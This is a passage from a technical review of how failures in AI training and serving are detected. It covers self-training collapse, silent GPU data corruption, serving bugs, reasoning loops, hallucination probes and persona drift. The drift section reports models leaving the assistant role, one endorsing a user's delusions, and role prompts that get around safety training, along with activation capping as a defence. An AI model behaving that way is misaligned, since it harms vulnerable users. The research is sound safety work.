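The fall in entropy may partly reflect the sampling temperature of 0.7 that Zhang used to generate the stories. Temperature, T, is a setting that raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature below 1 favours likely tokens. If a model gives one token 80% and another 20%, sampling at 0.7 produces them 88% and 12% of the time. A second generation that learns those frequencies perfectly and is sampled the same way will produce 94% and 6%, and by the fourth the split is 99.7% to 0.3%. The temperature setting alone can therefore make entropy collapse, even when each model learns its training data perfectly.

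Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, varied the temperature while training GPT-2 on its own text for nine generations. Srivastava's entropy describes word frequencies in the generated text, whereas Zhang's describes the model's predictions, so the two don't necessarily rise and fall together.

| Training temperature | Change in entropy (bits) | Change in number of distinct words | Perplexity on real text |
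|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −3.39 | −95% | 11.6 times as high |
| 1.0 | +0.08 | −43% | 3.8 times as high |
| 1.25 | +4.36 | +172% | 45 times as high |

All three models got worse, but an alarm for falling entropy would have detected only the first. At a temperature of 1, the model lost many rare words but also used the most common ones less, so its entropy barely changed.

Srivastava therefore tried an alarm that responds to a rise or fall in both the number of distinct words and the dominance of the most common word. It caught all 95 runs in which perplexity had at least doubled, but it also fired on all three models that had trained on human text, whose perplexity had improved by 40%. The alarm detects changes in a model, including those produced by useful training.

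An operator responding to an entropy alarm may also choose the wrong remedy. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced a rapid loss of variety in some experiments to vLLM, a program for running language models. With a fixed random seed, vLLM gave every request in a batch the same random draws and repeated them each generation, so the same tokens kept being chosen. The operator needed to change the seed, and adding real data would have treated only the symptom. The operator also needed to act quickly, because after three generations one model had learned a phrase favoured by the repeated draws and began 46% of its samples with it even under normal sampling.

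### Against cheaper alternatives

The training schedule was a strong baseline for comparison with Zhang's monitor, and the generation number is nearly as strong a baseline elsewhere. Across 16 settings, Srivastava found that the generation number identified degraded models with an AUROC of 0.908 without using any text. The change in the number of distinct words did better, with an AUROC of 0.970, but counting generations alone achieved most of that performance.

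Readings from inside the model may even do worse than measurements of the text. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own documents for six generations, keeping half the documents each time. One filter kept the documents on which the model's entropy was highest, while the other used only the text and kept those with the fewest repeated word sequences. Compared with random selection, the text filter increased the variety of three-word phrases by 42%, while the entropy filter made no significant difference. The model's entropy mostly reflected how familiar it was with the topic. The comparison somewhat favours the text filter because Mitchell scored the results on repetition and vocabulary. Each filter was also tested on only one chain of models.

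Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, also use only a model's outputs. They convert its answers into lists of numbers and measure how many independent directions these lists cover. Over 50 generations, the measure fell about ten times as far when each model continued from the previous model's weights as when training restarted from the original model. They call their method an early warning system but give no threshold, lead time or false-alarm rate.

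In *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, Mullett (2026) tested detectors on two other kinds of feedback loop, financial markets and a simulated film recommender. Detectors had to have a false-alarm rate between 3% and 7%, and none qualified. Autocorrelation, the sign of critical slowing down, raised false alarms in 5 of 38 normal market periods and detected 1 of 16 disruptions. On the recommender, Mullett's own detector raised no alarm for any of the 35,584 failures. Mullett has not yet run the test on language models that train on their own text.

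For these loops, choosing a safe share of real data at the start may help an operator more than watching for trouble later. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) offers a way to choose that share before seeing how the loop turns out. It defines failure in advance as losing more than half of the most typical examples of a rare category after six generations. Counting everything in the category would not be enough. In one experiment with clothing pictures, bags still made up over a fifth of the output when the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

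They then train many models for a single generation and calculate how often a full loop would fail at each share of real data. For nine of ten simple generators, the forecast failure rates were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, whose behaviour kept changing between generations, the error was 16.4 points. An operator can't use such a forecast to tell whether a particular loop is about to fail. A monitor could make that possible, but it would be worth running only if it worked better than using a well-chosen fixed share of real data. This is most plausible where real data are scarce or their quality changes over time.

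## Faulty chips and serving errors

A sound model can fail because the chips running it miscalculate. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong number without raising an error. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes these errors to faults in parts of a chip's logic that hardware safeguards don't cover. Software can also cause errors in a working model's answers, for example by sending requests to the wrong servers or translating the model's code into faulty instructions.

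A failure here is a result that differs from what working hardware and software would produce from the same input. It becomes a collapse if the damage lasts until someone removes the machine, reloads a checkpoint or fixes the software.

### How often chips corrupt training

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI arithmetic. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of the run, and Meta attributed six of them (1.4%) to silent data corruption. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google expected such corruption to affect its first Gemini models every week or two.

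A later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs had 37 interruptions from silent corruption and other numerical errors, 5.5% of all its interruptions. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues traced all 37 to seven servers, after investigations that took from several hours to several days (*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, 2026). Meta could have avoided up to 30 of these interruptions if it had identified each server the first time it caused one. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

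These counts include only the corruption that somebody noticed. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Aegis, a monitor that checked ByteDance's training runs over 35 million GPU-hours. It found 18 incidents of corruption on 13 GPUs, only three of which had caused a visible failure. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, and a run on 100,000 GPUs about every 19 hours. As ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs, the number of incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second.

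Testing new chips isn't enough, because chips wear out. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared about a year later. Once a GPU starts making errors, it usually makes more of them over time. The hardware's sensors didn't reveal the faults, since temperatures, clock speeds and memory error counts all looked normal.

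Engineers can easily mistake a faulty chip for a software bug. In one of ByteDance's cases, a GPU miscounted some tokens, and the program crashed later, at a line of code that was correct. In another, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint, and the loss spiked in six of them, at different steps. That suggested a hardware fault, because a spike caused by the data or the optimizer tends to return at nearly the same step, as it did in K2-Horizon's training.

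### Faulty machines beside healthy ones

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, measured how real faults affect a model. A cloud provider gave them access to 15 machines that had failed its tests because of silent errors. They paired each one with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. Their compiler, which turns a program into chip instructions, fixed the order of every operation, so any two healthy machines produced identical numbers and every difference within a pair came from the fault.

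One error can corrupt everything computed after it, so the team first kept errors from carrying forward. After each half of every layer, they compared the two machines' results and replaced the faulty machine's numbers with the healthy machine's. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors under these conditions. The worst got 2.9% of the numbers in its attention calculations wrong on the forward pass, while several others got fewer than one in a billion wrong. The errors often came in bursts, and some results were off by more than 100 times the correct value.

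Next, the team let errors build up within a training step and reset the weights after it. They measured the error in the gradient as

|g′ − g| / |g|

where g is the healthy machine's gradient and g′ the faulty machine's. It never exceeded 5.1%.

Finally, they stopped correcting anything. The weights of the paired models drifted apart, but their loss curves were indistinguishable. One machine matched its partner for 450 steps and then began to drift quickly. Most machines drifted at similar rates even though some made errors far more often than others, which suggests that training amplifies any small difference. An operator therefore couldn't use the amount of drift to judge how faulty a machine is.

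Drift doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate. When the team fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than if the team had shuffled the training data differently. On one task, CosmosQA, the loss on one faulty machine spiked near the end of training, and the finished model scored 0%, compared with 90.8% for the healthy machine's. Two other machines had spikes earlier in the same task, and their models recovered to 90.3%.

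In a large training run, one faulty machine contributes only a small part of each gradient, so its errors would usually matter less than they did here. But a single enormous value can still spread to every machine when the machines combine their gradients. The experiment may have missed some errors because its constant comparisons left the chips less busy, which reduced mistakes on at least one machine.

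### Three faults in Claude

Faults in serving software reach users directly. In August and early September 2025, three such faults overlapped in Anthropic's Claude models. The company describes each in detail in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

The earliest was a routing error. From August 5, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. The error affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced load between servers misrouted many more requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some had many messages misrouted, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

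On August 25, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might include Thai characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The remaining fault was in the compiler for the same chips. Before Claude picks a token, the software finds the most probable candidates, and at the time it used a fast approximate method. For some batch sizes and model settings, the compiled method returned completely wrong results, and the most probable token could be dropped from the candidates. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault. Anthropic removed the workaround in late August, believing it had fixed the underlying problem. The fault was hard to reproduce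 because it appeared and disappeared with unrelated changes, such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The postmortem doesn't give the share of traffic affected by either TPU fault.

Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and trial releases to small groups. These missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An average score also hides a fault that affects few requests. If a model solves 80% of test questions normally and 60% when misrouted, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers its average by 0.16 percentage points, but chance alone typically moves a score on 1,000 questions by about 1.3 points.

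Users noticed the faults first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback until late August, when it opened an investigation. Its caution is understandable, since Willison observes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints surged on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic deployed the routing fix on September 4, 30 days after the error began.

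Anthropic then added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process, switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens, and developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. This last change is the most likely to catch another routing error, because a test sent directly to a correctly configured server would miss it.

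### Checking by repetition

The most direct check for a faulty chip is to repeat its calculation on another machine. This works only if both machines do every operation in the same order, because rounding can otherwise make their results differ. At ByteDance, enforcing a fixed order changed the time per training step by less than 0.01%. Google also repeated calculations to find faulty hardware while training Gemini, and scanned idle and spare machines for corruption.

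Zheng and colleagues built a system called SDCHunter that splits a cluster into two halves and gives both the same data. It compares short fingerprints of the numbers that pass between groups of layers. A mismatch identifies a suspect group of machines, which ByteDance removes so that training can resume within an hour. SDCHunter then replays the calculation layer by layer to find the faulty GPU. The team compared it with other checks by injecting faults deliberately:

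| Check | Faults caught | Average delay (steps) | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 16% | 127 | 0% |
| Gradient norm | 17% | 109 | 0% |
| Limits on the optimizer's stored values | 33% | 25 | 1% |
| SDCHunter | 91% | 3 | 3.9% |
| Comparing all intermediate numbers | 100% | 0 | over 1,000% |

The loss missed five faults in six, so it is a poor monitor for this problem even though tracking it adds no overhead. SDCHunter did much better, but in production it starts only after something looks wrong, so it would not have been triggered by the 15 incidents that Aegis found without any visible failure. More detailed recording can also disturb the fault. Two defective GPUs made fewer errors when the team recorded their work closely.

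Ma and colleagues suggest checking workers continuously by having one spare worker repeat a different worker's calculation at each step. With 1,000 workers, this would add only 0.1% to the hardware, but it would check each worker just once every 1,000 steps.

### Checksums in matrix multiplication

A checksum can catch an error without a second machine. Suppose a chip multiplies these two matrices:

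A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8]

The semicolons separate rows. The correct product is [19 22; 43 50], and its rows add up to 41 and 93. The chip can also get those totals by adding up the rows of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplying A by the result:

1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41
3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

If the chip returns 23 instead of 22 in the product, the first row adds up to 42 and the totals don't match. The check takes little computation. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications, while calculating the totals the second way takes about 17 million.

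Rounding makes this harder, because the two totals differ slightly even on a healthy chip. Ma and colleagues found that checksums couldn't reliably detect the corruption on their machines. Lei and colleagues got better results by adding up the product inside the chip at higher precision, before the chip rounds it to BF16. For injected errors about as large as the normal rounding differences in this sum, their method caught 98%, while a version using rounded numbers caught none.

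When Aegis finds a mismatch, it repeats the suspect part of the calculation while the GPU would otherwise be idle, and reports corruption only if the results differ. Training software often computes the same activations twice to save memory, so Aegis also compares the two copies. This comparison accounted for 12 of its 18 detections, but it would miss a chip that made the same mistake both times. When every multiplication was monitored, these checks slowed training by about 2.4% on average. ByteDance reduced that to 0.86% by checking only a sample.

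Later searches found one faulty GPU that Aegis had missed. Aegis also gives a less certain warning when a checksum is far outside the range on other machines. ByteDance recorded 21 of these warnings. Eleven came from GPUs that proved faulty, and six came from one GPU that ByteDance strongly suspected but couldn't prove faulty. The warning's precision was therefore 52%, or 81% if the suspected GPU was faulty.

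Some systems concentrate on the most harmful errors. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that errors in the queries and keys used by attention cause lasting damage, so its system recomputes those queries and keys. Its full set of protections slows training by 1.65% to 6.76%. After an alarm, an operator can also recompute the latest training step. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) found that this effectively limited the damage in experiments on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

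### Known answers and reference models

Operators can also run a fixed test on a machine and compare the results with stored answers. The cloud provider that worked with Ma and colleagues does this with a small training run when it installs a machine and again when a customer returns it. The main drawback is that a thorough diagnostic test can occupy a GPU for hours.

Fixed tests miss many faults because a chip may fail only on particular operations or ranges of numbers. The manufacturer's tests detected two of eight faulty machines at ByteDance, while Aegis detected all eight. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the manufacturer, because the machines had entered service only after passing similar tests. Tests can also miss faults that rarely cause errors. One faulty GPU went wrong in only one of 50 identical training runs. At that rate, an operator would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance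 of seeing the fault.

An operator can check a model in service by sending the same text through the live system and a trusted copy, then comparing the probabilities they give to each next token. If the trusted copy gives "Paris" 97% and the live system gives it zero, something is broken, even if the live system's answer is acceptable. Small differences can be harmless, because different kinds of chip round differently, so the operator has to choose a threshold. Each comparison takes about as much computing as running the model once more, so checking one request in 1,000 would add roughly 0.1% to the total. The comparison would have to include the software that narrows down the candidate tokens to catch Anthropic's compiler fault, because the most probable token disappeared at that step. At the routing error's original rate of 0.8%, Anthropic would have needed about 370 independent test requests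 for a 95% chance that at least one was misrouted.

The same approach can locate a bug as well as detect it. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a faulty serving program's intermediate results with those of a trusted one to find the component where they diverge. On 17 real bugs from vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, its first diagnosis was right 80% of the time, at about $30 per case. It also found four new bugs that developers confirmed.

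### When the correct value is known

Once an operator has fixed the weights, input, software and order of operations, a calculation has one correct result, and any deviation from it is an error. The operator needs no examples of past failures to recognise the error, and can settle a doubtful alarm by repeating the calculation. Low entropy and long responses are harder to interpret because either can be a sign of trouble or of successful training.

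The correct result has to come from an independent source, though. Repeating a computation can expose a faulty chip but still miss faulty software, because two healthy chips running code affected by the same compiler bug can produce the same wrong answer. Engineers working on Anthropic's compiler fault had an independent check because the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

A model's beliefs and behaviour have no such reference. If training has taught a model something false, it will state it with exactly the probabilities its weights imply. Every check described here will pass, and so would a cryptographic proof that the computation was correct. Training a second model doesn't provide a reference either. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B twice on healthy hardware, changing only the order of the training data, the two models disagreed on 18.7% of the questions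 in one test, even though both had computed everything correctly.

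## Language models that go wrong during an answer or a conversation

A language model running correctly on working hardware can still lose track of a calculation, invent a court case or encourage a user's delusions. A monitor has to look for signs of these failures in the text, the output probabilities or the activations. How much warning these signs can give depends on the failure. A repetition loop has a definite start, an invented name is complete within a few tokens, and a chatbot may take a whole conversation to drift out of its role.

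### Unstable reasoning

Chen and Cheng's group looked for the point at which a model loses the thread of a problem. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, used only the probabilities of the 50 likeliest next tokens. At each step t they computed

I = D + H

H is the entropy of those probabilities, and D, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much they have changed since the previous step. It is the entropy of the two steps' averaged probabilities minus the average of their entropies:

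D = H((pₜ + pₜ₋₁)/2) − (H(pₜ) + H(pₜ₋₁))/2

With natural logarithms, D is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 0.69 when they have no tokens in common. An answer's instability score is its highest value of I.

The score predicts errors only weakly. Its AUROC for wrong answers was between 0.64 and 0.71 across six small models on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, it was between 0.57 and 0.68. When the team used only the first 50 tokens of each answer, the GSM8K range fell to 0.57–0.65. They present the score as a diagnosis and set no alarm threshold.

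Nearly all of this performance comes from entropy. In a test on 300 problems with one model, entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.650, the change D alone had 0.511, and the two together had 0.657. D probably adds little because neighbouring words in a sentence are usually different. A model might give "is" a probability of 97% after "The capital of France" and then give "Paris" 97% one step later. D is then close to its maximum even though nothing has gone wrong, because the two sets of likely tokens barely overlap. If D is near its maximum somewhere in almost every answer, its peak can't separate good answers from bad ones.

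High instability doesn't always mean failure. In 100 answers from Llama 3.2 1B, 46% were correct when instability peaked in the first quarter of the answer, compared with 14% when it peaked in the second half. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early peak leaves time to recover, but the 14% figure comes from only 14 answers. An operator can't use the timing of the peak while the model is writing, because it depends on the answer's final length and on whether a higher peak comes later. Looking only at the first 50 tokens avoids both problems. When instability peaked in the first quarter of those tokens, 54% of answers were correct, compared with 28% when it peaked in the second half.

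The score misses answers that are steady but wrong. On ReClor, a logic test, its AUROC was 0.054, meaning it usually rated correct answers as more likely to be wrong than incorrect ones. The model got only about 8 of 300 questions right, partly because of how the team matched its short answers to the key, so the exact AUROC means little.

### Reasoning that never ends

Reasoning models sometimes run out of tokens before they finish reasoning. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The model was given 200 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with a limit of 10,000 tokens each. It finished reasoning on 113 problems and got 96.5% of those right. It reached the limit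 while still reasoning on the other 87 and got 11.5% of those right. Those 87 attempts used almost two-thirds of all the tokens.

In a second run, the team trained probes to predict early whether the reasoning would finish. At token 50, a probe had an AUROC of 0.615, compared with 0.541 for a classifier that used entropy, repetition and length. At token 150, the probe on the best of the model's 28 layers reached 0.608. The probe beat the classifier at eight of nine positions, but its overall advantage was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063).

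Even 0.615 may overstate the probe's performance. Oladri and colleagues subtracted any AUROC below 0.5 from 1, so 0.4 would become 0.6. If they did this separately for each test group of about 40 answers, random guessing would average about 0.58.

A much simpler predictor, the problem's number, would probably have done better than the probe. AIME problems generally get harder as their numbers go up, and in the first run the correlation between a problem's number and whether the model finished had a magnitude of 0.43, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.75. The probe may have been picking up a weak signal of how hard the problem was.

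When models of this type don't finish reasoning, they are usually stuck in a loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that all the open reasoning models they tested looped when the software always or nearly always picked the most likely token. One small model looped in 30% of its answers, while the larger model it had learned from looped in 4%.

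They explain the difference with an example. Suppose the larger model takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the smaller model can't distinguish the correct step from four wrong ones, training spreads the 70% across all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact, still at 30%, is now the most likely choice, so the software picks it every time. Sampling more randomly breaks most loops, but the smaller model's answers stay longer than they need to be. Oladri and colleagues always picked the most likely token, against DeepSeek's advice, so their model may have failed more often than it would in normal use.

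### Warning of a loop

A loop strengthens itself once it starts. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that entropy dropped towards zero and that the activations at matching points in successive repetitions became almost identical. Before the wording repeated, the model often went over the same ideas in different words, starting many sentences with "But" or "Wait".

The team built an alarm on this earlier stage. A linear classifier gives each sentence a score x for how much its activations resemble those in a loop. A running total S then adds up whatever exceeds the normal level r:

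S(new) = max(0, S(old) + x − r)

With r = 0.2, scores of 0.5, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7 produce totals of 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.1. The total soon falls again after a single odd sentence but keeps rising during a run of them. The alarm fires when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences.

Across eight models, this alarm came before 64–76% of loops, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also fired on 24–34% of healthy answers. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it came before 74% of loops and fired on 24% of healthy answers. With those rates, about three-quarters of alarms would be real if half the answers looped. On SuperGPQA, a broad set of exam questions, the same model fell into this kind of loop 6% of the time, and at that frequency only about 16% of alarms would be real.

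The long lead also depends on which point counts as the start of the failure. Duan and colleagues measure the lead up to the first repeated wording. If the failure starts earlier, when the reasoning turns circular, some of these warnings detect a failure already under way. The alarm doesn't cover loops of repeated digits, which are common in long calculations.

The probes that De Negri and colleagues tested gave less advance warning but far fewer false alarms. About 3% of the answers in their test set for Apertus looped. The probe raised an alarm on all 116 of these and on roughly 200 answers that did not loop, a precision of about 37%. Two-thirds of the correct alarms came before the loop began.

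They also tried adjusting a copy of the model's layers to make an approaching loop easier for the probe to detect. The probe then flagged 52% of the last 256 tokens before a loop, up from 19%. But most of the extra flags fell in answers that already had a warning, so the share of loops with a warning in time rose only from 66% to 70%. The adjusted probe also needed a second pass through those layers for every token.

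Entropy is a poor warning of repetition loops because it falls only after the text has started to repeat. On Apertus, an entropy alarm typically fired 536 tokens after the loop began. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, high entropy was the bad sign, so an entropy monitor would need a separate rule for each failure.

Loops are less common in commercial models, which makes it harder to detect them with high precision. On 700 problems that Duan and colleagues designed to provoke loops, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped 62% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two commercial models from 2025, looped about 5% of the time with reasoning switched on, and neither looped on the study's two ordinary benchmarks.

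### Invented facts

Token entropy is also an imperfect way to detect invented facts, because it mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in *Nature* in 2024, is meant to separate the two. The method samples several of the model's answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups.

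Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times and words each answer differently. Entropy over the wordings is 3.3 bits. If all ten answers mean Canberra, semantic entropy is zero. If seven mean Canberra and three mean Sydney, it is 0.88 bits, a sign that the model may be guessing. Measuring semantic entropy requires generating several answers to check one, and it can't catch a model that gives the same false answer every time.

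Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect hallucinations in a single pass. They focused on items such as names, dates and citations, which are easy to locate in the text. Models wrote long answers to thousands of factual prompts, and Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each item and labelled it as supported or not. Items with too little evidence counted as invented.

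The labels were useful but noisy. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. When the team inserted errors into passages from Wikipedia, the labelling caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Some of the probes' apparent mistakes may therefore be labelling errors.

The probe scores every token as the model writes it, and an item's score is the highest among its tokens. This suits cases where most of an item is harmless, such as a birth date in which only the last digits are wrong. The team compared it with entropy on answers from Llama 3.3 70B:

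| Method | AUROC, long answers | Invented items caught at a 10% false-alarm rate, long answers | AUROC, short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| Probe with adjusted layers | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

Semantic entropy was at a disadvantage on the long answers because it was designed for short questions and the team had to adapt it. On short trivia answers from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, plain token entropy slightly outperformed the linear probe, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.92. The case for a probe is strongest in long answers, which mix true and false statements.

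The probes also worked across models. The team trained one on each of five models and tested it on text the others had generated. AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own text. So the probes seem to respond mostly to the claims in the text, and much less to the internal state of the model that generated it. Larger models made better detectors, perhaps because they encode more facts.

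These probes detect an invented name only as the model writes it, but software can still stop the answer before the user sees the name. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, by replacing the answer with "I don't know" whenever a probe's score crossed a threshold. Without the monitor, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With it, accuracy on the questions the model still answered rose as the threshold became stricter, but a meaningful cut in invented answers also removed about half of the correct ones.

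False alarms are a problem in long answers too. If four of the 40 names and dates in an answer are invented, the best probe in the table would flag about three of them, along with three or four correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production. The probes can also miss a false connection between two real things, such as a real judge credited with another judge's ruling.

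Researchers have done little to test whether any signal comes before the invented item. De Negri and colleagues say their timing test could cover invented entities, but in November 2026 they left this to future work. They also point out that a 2026 evaluation by Itkin marks where a hallucination starts but gives no credit for alarms raised before that point.

### Drift away from the assistant

Developers train chatbots to act as helpful assistants, but a model can drift from that role as a conversation goes on. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

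Researchers can measure such changes with persona vectors, a method from 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the calculation. A researcher collects answers that show a trait, such as flattery, and answers that don't, averages the activations in each group and subtracts the second average from the first. If the averages are (2, 5) and (1, 1), the vector is (1, 4), though real vectors have thousands of numbers. To measure the trait in a new answer, the researcher multiplies each of its activations by the matching number in the vector and adds up the results. Adding the vector to the activations while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

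Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied this idea to the assistant's whole character. They had three open models play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role, then averaged across roles and subtracted the result from the average for the models' normal answers. The resulting direction is the assistant axis, and a high reading means the model is behaving as it normally does. The axis also influences behaviour, since pushing activations in the opposite direction made the models readier to claim a human life story or, in some cases, to write mystical prose.

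To see when models drift, the team had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Readings stayed in the normal range in conversations about programming or editing, but fell in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The lowest readings followed messages in which the user disclosed emotional distress or pressed the model to describe its inner experience.

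This drift is less gradual than the word suggests, because the model's position on the axis depended mainly on what the user had just written. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next reading, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reading moved from the one before. A classifier that reads only the user's messages could capture much of the same information, so a monitor based on the axis should have to outperform that classifier.

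### Does drift come before harm?

Lu and colleagues tested this over two turns. They gave a model a role and a harmless question, took the reading, and then asked something harmful. The correlation between the first reading and the rate of harmful answers on the second turn was 0.39 to 0.52 in size, so the reading explained about 15–27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end rarely gave harmful answers, but distance from it didn't by itself make a model harmful. Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, even though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

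In this test, the reading came before the model's answer, but so did the instruction to play a demon. The result is therefore good evidence that the axis can identify a risky situation, but weaker evidence that slow drift leads to harm. Longer example conversations are consistent with drift leading to harm. In one, the reading for Qwen 3 32B fell as a user pressed the model about consciousness, and the model eventually endorsed the user's delusions despite mentions of a worried family. Lu and colleagues present these conversations as case studies and do not give an alarm threshold, lead time or false-alarm rate.

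They went straight to a remedy, which they call activation capping. If h is the activations, v the axis scaled to length 1 and τ the lowest reading allowed, the software replaces h with

h + v · max(τ − h·v, 0)

If τ is 3 and the reading is 1, this adds 2v and raises the reading to 3. A reading of 5 stays as it is. The team applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

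Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that use a role to get around a model's safety training. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence didn't fall overall. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because the team chose the best setting using these same tests. Without capping, these role prompts worked between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working.

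The chosen limit would work very badly as an alarm because it is near the average reading for ordinary assistant answers. About half of those answers probably fall below it and would trigger false alarms. The limit does little harm as a cap, because a small push towards normal behaviour hardly affects an answer that was already fine. QK-Clip had the same advantage in Kimi K2's training.

The finding that programming keeps a model in its role may not hold in longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed 23 models through long sessions of automated programming and found substantial drift in some of them, mostly in how they described themselves and in their tone. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Lu and colleagues' conversations may have been too short to show this drift, and the two studies measured different things.

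Drift is common in at least one practical use, a voice assistant for older adults. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) labels each of the assistant's turns by what was said, without looking at activations, and reports drift in 160 of 449 sessions (36%). In sessions on physical wellness, the share of drifting turns rose from 3% at the start to 38% about two-thirds of the way through.

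### Which of these is a collapse

A wrong or invented answer is a failure but not a collapse, because the model can usually answer the next question normally. An endless loop is much closer to a collapse, because it ends only when outside software cuts it off. Little help is needed, though, since a new attempt may succeed. When Pipis and colleagues had the larger model continue the text from just before one loop, it made progress without getting stuck. Some loops end by themselves, and De Negri and colleagues count answers with such loops as healthy.

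Drift has no natural point of failure, so an operator has to choose a limit, either on the reading or on the behaviour. A stricter limit on behaviour leaves less time between warning and failure. Drift is also often reversible. The voice assistant's episodes lasted about two turns on average. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, Qwen had taken on the role of an insider trader, and a series of ordinary practical questions brought its reading back to normal. It then refused the next harmful request about half the time. *ContextEcho* found that inserting a single prompt largely restored the assistant's tone, while shortening the session's history did so unreliably.

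Outsiders can measure some of these signals without the model's weights:

| Signal | What an outsider needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy and the instability score | Output probabilities | Weak at predicting errors, and late for loops |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers to the same question | Misses consistent errors |
| Repetition rules | The text | Detect loops but rarely warn of them |
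| Probe for invented facts | The text and a second, open model | Many false alarms |
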